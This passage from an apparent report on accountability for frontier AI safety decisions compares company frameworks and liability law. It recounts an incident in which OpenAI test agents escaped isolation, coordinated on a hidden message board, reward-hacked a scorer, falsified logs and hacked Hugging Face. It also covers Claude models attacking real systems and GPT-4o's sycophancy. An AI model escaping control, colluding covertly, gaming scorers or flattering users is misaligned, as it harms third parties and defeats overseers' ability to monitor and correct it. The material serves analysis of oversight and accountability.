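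Meta refers to a leadership team and commits clearly to stopping development if its safeguards fail. Microsoft gives designated senior executives authority over risk, and its internal auditors can examine how the company applies the framework. xAI is the vaguest, saying only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", and someone still has to decide which risks are justifiable.

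The table's entries for these four companies come from the same assessment, and "unclear" means the assessment found no clear rule. Anthropic's row follows version 2.2, except for the Trust's power to request an outside review, which comes from version 3.2.

| Company | Who prepares the evidence? | Who recommends? | Who decides? | Who can override or check? | Who is told? | Is the decision owner named? |
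|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff, in two reports | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board can reverse the decision | Board committee, and the public for major releases | By office |
| Anthropic | Staff, in two reports | No standing committee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The Trust can request an outside review of Risk Reports | Board, Trust and, in summary, the public | By office |
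| Google DeepMind | Company staff | Unclear | An "appropriate governance function" | No clear board role | Governments, in some serious cases | No |
| Meta | Company staff | Leaders from several disciplines | A leadership team | No clear board role | The public, through model documentation | Only as a group |
| Microsoft | Company staff | Unclear | Designated senior executives | Internal auditors | The public, through model documentation | Only as a group |
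| xAI | Company staff | Unclear | Unclear | No clear board role | The public, in part | No |

### What the EU asks companies to allocate

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for developers of the most capable models to allocate four kinds of responsibility.

The first responsibility is overseeing the whole process, which a board committee might take on. Someone also has to manage the risks and lead the response to serious incidents. The Code suggests giving this job to executives such as the head of research or the head of product. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, should support and monitor that work. Internal or external auditors should tell the board whether the process is adequate. Companies have to give all these people enough staff,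 money, information and computing power.

In the Code's example, the chief risk officer does not also run research or product development. That separation would address the problem with Anthropic's officer, because the person who monitors a decision would not be the person who made it. But the Code lets companies adapt the roles to their own structure, and a company can define all four without telling the public who holds them.

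OpenAI publicly assigns responsibility mostly to companies. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for following the EU Code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risks, the EU's term for the most serious risks from general-purpose models. Regulators therefore know which company to contact, but the public cannot learn from the document who judged that a filter was good enough. The document is only a public summary of the framework OpenAI keeps for EU purposes, so the EU AI Office may know more.

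### Twelve frameworks compared

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, compares the frameworks of 12 companies. The researchers based their 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking, and scored each company from 0% to 100% on each one. They combined the scores, giving more weight to the criteria they thought more important. Two of them made the initial scores and two others reviewed them.

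The median company scored 18%. Anthropic came top with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A hypothetical company that matched the highest score any company earned on each criterion would have scored 54%.

The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% and the imaginary company scored 75%. Methods for estimating the risks of new models may not exist yet, but banks and power stations have long had risk committees and internal auditors. Even so, seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero.

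Most companies did reasonably well on rules for go/no-go decisions. Ten scored at least 50%, and six scored 75%, because they set out criteria for releasing a model and explained who applies them. They did much worse on risk ownership, which concerns who has to manage the danger before and after a release. Only Microsoft, with 75%, explicitly designated people to own risks, and nine companies scored 25% or less.

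These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so a company with careful engineers could score badly because its policy is short, or score well on a policy it ignores. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document that describes a model and its tests. The criteria also involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The low scores partly result from comparing a young industry with much older ones, but at least one AI developer had already committed to each of the practices behind the score of 54%.

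### Who interprets a threshold?

A threshold limits executives only if somebody else can tell when a model has crossed it. OpenAI makes that determination using "holistic judgment" about all the available evidence, including how good the tests were. This is sensible, because a mechanical rule would treat a bad test like a good one, but it also means outsiders will find it hard to show that a determination broke the rules.

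In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work, rather than rely on that judgement alone.

Developers can limit this discretion by deciding in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI says in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out. This approach would probably settle the question for Tern, because the confidence interval in the biology trial ran up to 49 percentage points, so the trial could not rule out a large effect. But OpenAI does not promise to do this every time, and the advisory group would also have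 to agree on what "rule out" means.

### Who can change the policy?

Executives who can change a threshold can avoid a dispute over whether a model has crossed it. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final version left them out. xAI may have had a good reason, such as a belief that the thresholds were badly chosen, but nobody outside the company can tell without an explanation.

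At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, and leadership then decides, as it does for releases. Several senior officers can propose changes to the newer framework, and the legal department oversees the process and determines which changes are needed. OpenAI presents important changes to the board committee and the Irish board for oversight. It publishes its reasons within 30 days of making the changes, so it could release a model under the new rules before publishing those reasons.

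Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy gave executives less direct control over the text. The board had to approve the policy, and the company consulted the Trust about changes. Anthropic also publishes marked-up copies of its revisions. It still published four versions between 24 February and 26 May 2026, the last of which revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Frequent revisions can be a sign that a company is learning, and an old threshold may describe the wrong danger. But they also make it harder to hold anyone to a promise, because a critic has to establish which version applied on the day of the decision.

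### Should executives decide?

One good reason to leave the decision with executives is that they control the money and staff, so they can order another month of tests or pay for a better filter. OpenAI's framework makes the chief executive, or a delegate, responsible for both the decision and the resources. Another reason is that one person is easier to blame than a committee, as Wilson argued about officials.

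Rigid rules can also produce bad work. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. The company finished one round three days late and said the extra time had allowed its staff to do better tests. It then lengthened the interval to six months and concluded that it needed more flexibility in its policies.

Executives sometimes choose caution. Help Net Security reports that the stricter security rules OpenAI adopted in 2026 caused significant costs and delays to its research. In November, OpenAI wrote that it was also holding back models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. However, most of this followed an attack by OpenAI's models on another company, when caution was unusually easy to defend, so it is weaker evidence of what executives would do about a similar risk that had not yet made the news.

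SaferAI's researchers argue that other hazardous industries separate the people who assess risks from those who decide, because commercial pressure can otherwise override safety. Few AI companies have documented such a separation. Even an honest chief executive could accept a risk that is not in the public's interest, because people outside the company would bear much of the harm from a model like Tern.

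Giving the Safety Advisory Group a veto would not solve this problem, because being able to estimate a risk does not give its members the authority to accept that risk for other people. They might also block useful models too readily if people blamed them for accidents but never for delays. A board has a better claim to a veto, particularly if some of its members have no financial stake in the launch. This seems feasible, since the framework of Naver, a South Korean company, leaves final decisions to the board or its risk management committee. But directors who see only a two-page summary would depend on the testers as much as the executives do.

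A smaller change would be to make it harder for executives to overrule advice quietly. OpenAI already records the advisory group's reasoning, lets employees ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, and promises to publish its reasons for going ahead with major releases. Its Preparedness Framework does not specifically require it to publish whether the chief executive followed the group's advice. With that requirement, the chief executive could still release a model against the advice, but would have to explain why to the board and the public.

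## Who answers when a safety judgement turns out wrong?

Developers' rules about who decides mostly cover releases, but a safety judgement can go wrong long before then. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during internal tests at OpenAI. No human directed the AI agents that carried it out, but OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks and let the work continue.

### What did OpenAI's staff decide?

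OpenAI tested how good its models were at hacking by giving agents ExploitGym, a set of problems that involve finding and exploiting flaws in software. It disabled certain safeguards so the results would show the models' full abilities, according to its technical report on the incident. The agents had no direct access to the internet, and OpenAI meant them to work separately, but they could all reach Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages. During training runs in May, agents had already learned to use Artifactory to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

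| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents getting internet access they should not have had | One team noticed, but OpenAI later admitted weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
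| 5–7 July | A crash of Artifactory, and signs of unauthorised administrator access to it | Responders rebuilt it with tighter controls, and the tests resumed |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert about unusual use of credentials | Investigators linked the agents to the break-in and stopped the ExploitGym runs |

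The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The judgement of 27 June looks the most important, because it came two weeks earlier and the people who made it knew about the message board. A shared message board meant the separation between agents had failed, whatever they were using it for. The alert may have seemed like a sign that the test was working, because a hacking test is bound to produce some traffic that looks like hacking.

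Eight days later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board, or did not see why it mattered. They treated the damage to Artifactory as an ordinary security problem and, by that standard, handled it fairly well. Their teams closed the known holes and told the supplier the next day. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

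OpenAI published a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as the technical report. It mentions what the team saw in late May, but not the advice of 27 June. OpenAI is franker there about some early signals, conceding that they "should have" led to an earlier response, whereas in the technical report it wrote that they "could have".

It is hard to tell who had the authority to stop the tests. OpenAI describes the people involved by role, and the on-call staff only "advised", so somebody else may have had the final say. In practice, their advice was enough for the run to continue. OpenAI now plans to clarify "decision rights" for pausing a run and approving its restart, which suggests they were unclear in June. It is also building tools to let responders shut down tests quickly.

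Other people had already made the attack harder to notice. OpenAI had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. If so, someone at OpenAI knew about the precaution, and someone else decided to go without it, or perhaps no particular person made that decision.

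### Who has answered for it?

OpenAI has explained a good deal. It published its technical report within six weeks of disclosing the attack and invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

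The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment but accepted free use of its models. Their remit covered the agents but not OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, this removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators influenced some judgement calls about the text.

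In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN panel of 40 experts, concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". The panel worked from published disclosures and research. It reviewed options for governments without recommending any, and it has no power to punish a company.

Courts may impose consequences. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth and speed before safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted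 losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of these incidents public. No court has ruled on the state's claims.

The law professor Daniel Ho, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), sees two possible benefits in the lawsuit. A judge could order better monitoring, and discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Discovery might show who gave the advice on 27 June and what they knew, unless the parties settle first. So far, in Bovens's terms, the company has provided information and faced some debate, but the individuals who made the judgements have done neither in public.

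Anthropic's incidents had a different cause. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It found them only because a competitor's accident had prompted it to look. Another company supplied the test environment. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. It still judged their behaviour misaligned because they had disregarded evidence that the targets were real, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. On that account, responsibility is shared by the models, whoever configured the environment and whoever at Anthropic should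 have checked it.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands. He objected to blaming whoever is at the top, because a leader may have had no real part in the decision, and to blaming the whole organisation, because that excuses individuals who could have acted differently. He preferred to judge each person by what they contributed, what they knew or should have known, and whether they were free to act otherwise.

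By that standard, many people at OpenAI bear a little responsibility. Some trained a model to be unusually persistent. Others gave it ExploitGym, although OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Somebody gave the agents a shared password for Artifactory. Each choice was defensible on its own, and probably none would have caused the attack without the others. The on-call staff knew more about the message board than the leaders, who had more power to act. But ignorance only partly excuses a leader whose job includes making sure that warnings arrive.

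The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She added three other barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable and therefore nobody's fault, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for what it does.

OpenAI's explanation of the agents' cheating comes close to treating it as an inevitable bug. Developers call it reward hacking when a model finds an unintended way to score well. OpenAI said that it had patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it had seen but that some could still slip through (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). That is probably true of every developer, but engineers who expect some faults to slip through have more reason to watch the tests closely.

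It is also easy to blame the computer when it is an agent that makes plans. OpenAI called the attack evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". That is accurate, but humans chose the test, the safeguards and the monitoring. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit that has sued OpenAI, argues that developers cannot escape the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it", according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*.

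The idea of ownership without liability fits this case less well. Software licences usually limit what a customer can claim, but Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's research model and had never agreed to take part in a test. But OpenAI owns most of the evidence, so outsiders depend on it to find out who was careless.

### The nearest human

When many people contribute to a failure, it can be hard to hold anyone responsible, but sometimes one person takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, the nearest human may be blamed despite having had little control over it, which protects the system's designers and its reputation. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Prosecutors did not charge Uber but charged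 the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The on-call staff of 27 June could easily become a moral crumple zone. They gave the advice that proved wrong, but they had not chosen the test's design, switched off its safeguards or left out the monitors. OpenAI's report does not blame them. Elish's idea is a reason to look beyond the nearest person, but it doesn't make that person innocent. The driver in Arizona was watching a video instead of the road, and the on-call staff knew about the message board.

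OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts may put more people in this position. California's complaint describes an agent that escaped during a training run on 20 September. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that alert was severe enough for the rule to apply, whoever was on duty is easy to identify and blame. An investigator would also need to know how many false alarms that person had handled that week, and whether anyone had ever been criticised for stopping a run unnecessarily. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdowns, which would relieve the people on duty of some of this responsibility.

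### Should every decision have a named owner?

Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to name a senior person as the owner of every consequential decision, and to record the decision before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Staff would later add what happened. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would see a summary that named the owner but not the challengers, so that junior employees could object safely.

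The named owner might become a scapegoat. A company could put one executive's name on a decision that 50 people shaped, dismiss the executive after an accident and change nothing else. Sensible people might also refuse the role, or accept it and approve nothing risky. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare that caution to a surgeon keeping his death rate down by turning away very sick patients.

They propose that reviewers judge the decision rather than its outcome. Reviewers would ask whether the decision's owner disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. An owner who did all this could defend a reasonable decision that ended badly. Ignoring a warning without giving a reason would remove that defence. The review would also cover the conditions in which the owner decided, such as missing monitors or a rushed schedule.

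This is a good standard, but people find it hard to apply. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to judge the same medical decisions with different results. People rated the thinking behind a decision as worse when the patient did badly. Reviewers who look at a decision only after a disaster will have the same trouble. They might judge more fairly if they also examined a random sample of decisions that ended well, because they would see how often careful people take similar risks.

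A record could also be useful even if nobody blamed its author. Suppose that on 27 June somebody had written that agents were exchanging messages despite being separated, that nobody knew what else they could reach, and that the run would continue anyway. The leaders who dealt with the crash on 5 July could have read this before the tests resumed. The on-call staff might also have changed their minds while writing it. For this to work, the rule would need to cover decisions to continue as well as decisions to start.

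A company's lawyers may be less enthusiastic, because the same record would help anyone who sued. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that good documentation lowers the liability of responsible developers. It cites research in which judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry said that documentation could reduce an operator's exposure. Documentation presumably increases a careless developer's exposure, so the companies that most need records have a reason not to keep them. Voluntary records may therefore come mainly from companies that were already fairly careful.

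### What can the company lose?

Three laws written for AI allow governments to fine developers.

| Law | Maximum fine | What a company can be fined for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Failing to publish or follow its safety framework, failing to report a critical incident, or misleading the public about catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
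| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Breaching similar duties, including a duty to report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaching the duties on general-purpose models | Fines possible since August 2026 |

SB 53 turns some of a company's promises into legal duties. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* explains that large developers have to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. A developer that promises less in its framework therefore has less to comply with. The law also protects some employees who report dangers.

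The duty to report incidents under SB 53 is narrow. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Deception by a model can also count if the model uses it to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents at OpenAI falsified parts of their own logs, so a prosecutor could argue that this provision applied. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the agents were trying to fool a test's scorer and that there was no prospect of catastrophe. Somebody at the company has to decide whether the incident qualifies before the state hears of it.

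Bonta uses older and broader law to claim that OpenAI engaged in unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and that its testing was a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The suit names two OpenAI entities and 100 "Does", people or companies the state may identify later. If the court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both entities, the total would be only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, such as by counting misleading statements. Even so, OpenAI probably has more to lose from the other remedies, which include giving up profits and obeying a court order about how it tests models.

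European fines could be much larger. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum of €600 million. But the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The model that led the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, played a smaller part. To fine OpenAI, the EU AI Office would have to show that the company had a duty under the Act covering one of the models at the time, or that its procedures for its released models were also at fault.

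The victims of an accident can sue as well. In American negligence law, a company cannot defend itself just by showing that its competitors were equally careless. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio, even though most tugboats had none. The court compared the low cost of a radio with the value of the cargo. OpenAI's reply that every major developer has the same problem would not help much against such a claim. A court would ask how much it would have cost to run existing monitors on the tests.

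The EU has no liability law specific to AI, because it abandoned a proposed directive in early 2025. Its revised rules on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software. Only individuals can bring claims under these rules, not companies such as Hugging Face.

### Can directors and executives be personally liable?

Many American companies, including OpenAI's business arm, are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a duty to oversee the company. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing in this duty, but they have to show bad faith, so an honest mistake about how much risk to take is not enough. Directors are liable if they made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks, or if they had one and consciously ignored its warnings.

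The best-known recent example is the shareholder lawsuit against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. A Delaware judge allowed it to proceed in 2021. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly and had no means of hearing employees' safety complaints. The directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Insurers paid, and the money went to Boeing because the claim belonged to the company.

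OpenAI's directors are better placed than Boeing's were, since they have a Safety and Security Committee. Shareholders would find it hard to show that the directors consciously ignored the message board if nobody had told them about it. Delaware's rule gives directors more reason to set up a channel for bad news than to make sure it works well. A Delaware court held in 2023 that executives also have oversight duties within their own areas, but in 2025 the state narrowed the range of internal documents that shareholders can normally inspect before they sue, which will make these cases harder to prepare. People outside the company cannot bring such cases.

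American criminal law goes further in a few industries. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive can be guilty of an offence they did not know about if they had the authority to prevent it and did not. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rodents in a food warehouse, even though he had delegated sanitation to others. He was fined $250. Two executives of an egg company later received three-month prison sentences under the same doctrine after a salmonella outbreak.

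The doctrine still applies, but only where a statute creates such an offence. Prosecutors use it mainly for food and drugs, and sometimes for pollution. No federal statute creates one for AI safety, and the main computer-crime law requires intentional access, which would be hard to prove against an executive whose AI agents had escaped. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order discouraging prosecutions for regulatory offences that require no guilty intent.

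Britain uses a less severe method for banks. Since 2016 each senior manager has needed a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish the manager personally, but only if they show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that a supplier was ready for a 2018 computer migration, which locked customers out of their accounts. They had already fined the bank £48.65 million.

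This is probably the closest existing model for a named decision owner. Regulators judged Abarca on what he did to check the supplier and did not treat the failed migration alone as proof of fault. But they have punished few people this way, and the case took five years. In July 2025 the government and regulators proposed to simplify the regime while keeping senior managers' responsibility. The regime does not cover AI developers. If it had covered OpenAI, one of the company's executives would have had written responsibility for the safety of internal tests, and would have had to show what they did to make sure warnings reached them.

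Some American officials want to hold executives responsible by other routes. In a June 2026 complaint about harm from ChatGPT, the Florida Attorney General asked a court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for reckless and wilful conduct. National Law Review reports that the state later cited the attack on Hugging Face when it asked for a temporary injunction. Florida would have to connect Altman to the conduct it complains about, and his authority over releases does not prove that he knew about a test on 27 June.

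### Are engineers and evaluators liable?

After the 737 MAX crashes, prosecutors charged one technical employee with fraud. They alleged that Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft, had misled the US aviation regulator about the plane's flight-control software. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him about an important change. A jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. No senior Boeing executive went on trial over the crashes. The company paid large sums under an agreement with the government, and a judge dismissed the criminal case against it in November 2025 at the government's request.

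In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown. Russian hackers had used the company's software to enter government networks, and the SEC alleged that Brown and the company had misled investors about its security. A judge threw out most of the claims in 2024. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025 and cannot bring them again.

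Technical staff can be prosecuted too. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing an investigation and concealing a crime, after he hid a data breach from regulators. He received three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. In all three cases the accusation was about what somebody told others or kept from them, and none of the men was prosecuted merely for judging a technical risk badly.

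A doctor or civil engineer who makes a serious mistake can also lose their licence, but AI engineers do not need one. American states license some engineers, but many who work for manufacturers are exempt, and software developers rarely need a licence. The national body for engineering exams introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 and withdrew it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. An evaluator dismissed for carelessness can go to work for another company.

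A licence for evaluators would be hard to design while they still disagree about how to measure what a model can do. It might punish people for departing from methods that turn out to be wrong. But it could cover some less disputed duties, such as reporting results honestly and passing on evidence that a safeguard has failed. The risk of losing a licence could also give evaluators a reason to refuse an employer who wanted a misleading summary.

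### Who is exposed in practice?

The company is the main target of legal action, because it has the money and the law usually treats employees' mistakes at work as the company's own. In California, it generally also has to cover losses employees incur in doing their jobs. Fines under American AI laws are small for a large developer, so court orders, European fines and victims' claims matter more.

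Directors face little personal risk if they set up a reporting system and respond to the reports, and insurance often covers settlements. Executives have the most authority, but outside a few regulated industries a prosecutor or claimant usually has to link them to a particular act or statement. The most likely penalty for an engineer who makes an honest mistake is losing their job. The legal risk rises sharply if the engineer lies about the mistake or hides it.

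An on-call engineer who wrongly lets a test continue may therefore suffer more than the executive who left the monitors off, even though neither is likely to appear in court. Whether either suffers at all depends mostly on their employer, which has its own reasons to blame a junior employee or nobody in particular.

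## What happens when technical staff object?

Engineers who think a decision is wrong can object before anyone acts on it. Suppose a tester believes that two weeks was too short to test Tern for cyberattacks. A right to speak lets her tell the executives so without losing her job. A right to a written answer also lets her make them explain in writing why they are releasing Tern anyway, and a power to stop lets her delay the release. Organisations promise the right to speak far more readily than the other two.

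### The night before Challenger

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Forecasters expected temperatures below freezing, and Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues thought the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would seal too slowly in the cold to hold back the hot gas. They recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest previous launch.

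Thiokol's engineers made their case by telephone to the NASA managers who supervised the boosters. One of the managers, Lawrence Mulloy, pointed out that gas had also leaked past the O-rings on a warm day. He objected to setting a new temperature rule the night before a launch, and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

Thiokol's managers then asked to confer in private. The most senior, Jerald Mason, told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to recommend the launch without giving the engineers a vote. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody at Thiokol's end spoke. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative in Florida, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people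 aboard died.

Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, that the engineers had been asked to prove the launch unsafe, when they normally had to prove it safe. The evidence they showed that night was not enough to prove it unsafe. The people on the call had compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, and found no clear link between temperature and damage among them.

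The Commission also counted the flights without O-ring damage. Heat had damaged O-rings on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage. If Thiokol had needed to prove the launch safe, its engineers could have stopped it without this comparison.

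The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed the advice at the urging of NASA, a major customer they wanted to accommodate. It also found that the officials who gave final approval never heard about the engineers' objection. The Commission thought these officials would probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a rival explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, the managers mostly followed NASA's rules. Engineers had first seen O-ring damage in 1981. Each time it recurred, they analysed it, decided that the joint still had a margin of safety, and recommended flying again. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a warning sign as routine. By 1986 the engineers were arguing against their own earlier conclusions. The organisation expected numerical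 evidence, but part of their case was a feeling that the cold was outside their experience.

If the Commission was right, NASA needed a way to get objections to the top. That might not have been enough if Vaughan was right, because the top officials might have found the objection as weak as Mulloy did. Vaughan better explains why experienced people thought it was weak, though the Commission's account is better on why it stopped where it did. NASA would have needed both a better channel for objections and an earlier, independent look at what its engineers had learned to accept. OpenAI's on-call staff may have made a similar mistake about the agents' message board in June 2026.

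NASA did not fly another shuttle for 32 months. After McDonald testified, Thiokol moved him to a lesser job and restored him only when the Commission and members of Congress protested. He then led the redesign of the joint. Boisjoly left the company and said colleagues had shunned him.

### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. Some expert testers said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), they were more worried about tone and style, and did not explicitly report sycophancy, a model's tendency to please people at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but its release process did not test for it.

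The update did well in automated tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had to choose between these favourable results and what it called "the subjective flags of the expert testers", and it went with the results. The update reached all users on 25 April. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later, on Sunday night, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

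One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks may have made it more agreeable. The trial with users also relied on measures such as these ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in it. The testers were the only check that did not depend on users' approval or a list of known problems.

OpenAI admitted the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to let problems with a model's deception or personality block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of smaller updates.

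These promises make it easier for testers to raise a problem they cannot yet measure. But OpenAI attributed the decision to "we" throughout, and did not say who had weighed the testers' doubts. It also did not promise to reply to the next tester with a vague worry.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

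The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three researchers, Balesni, Korbak and Wang, all said they had raised concerns inside OpenAI about new model designs that would be harder to understand or control. Balesni and some colleagues wrote a proposal for AI companies to avoid designs that hide a model's written reasoning, and he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation, had argued that METR would get too little access. Wang had signed a public letter calling for slower AI development.

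In September a news site reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI began investigating the leak. Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had worked on METR's inquiry. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential. Security staff examined the three researchers' phones and found that some of the three had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on the app Signal. A week later the company dismissed all three.

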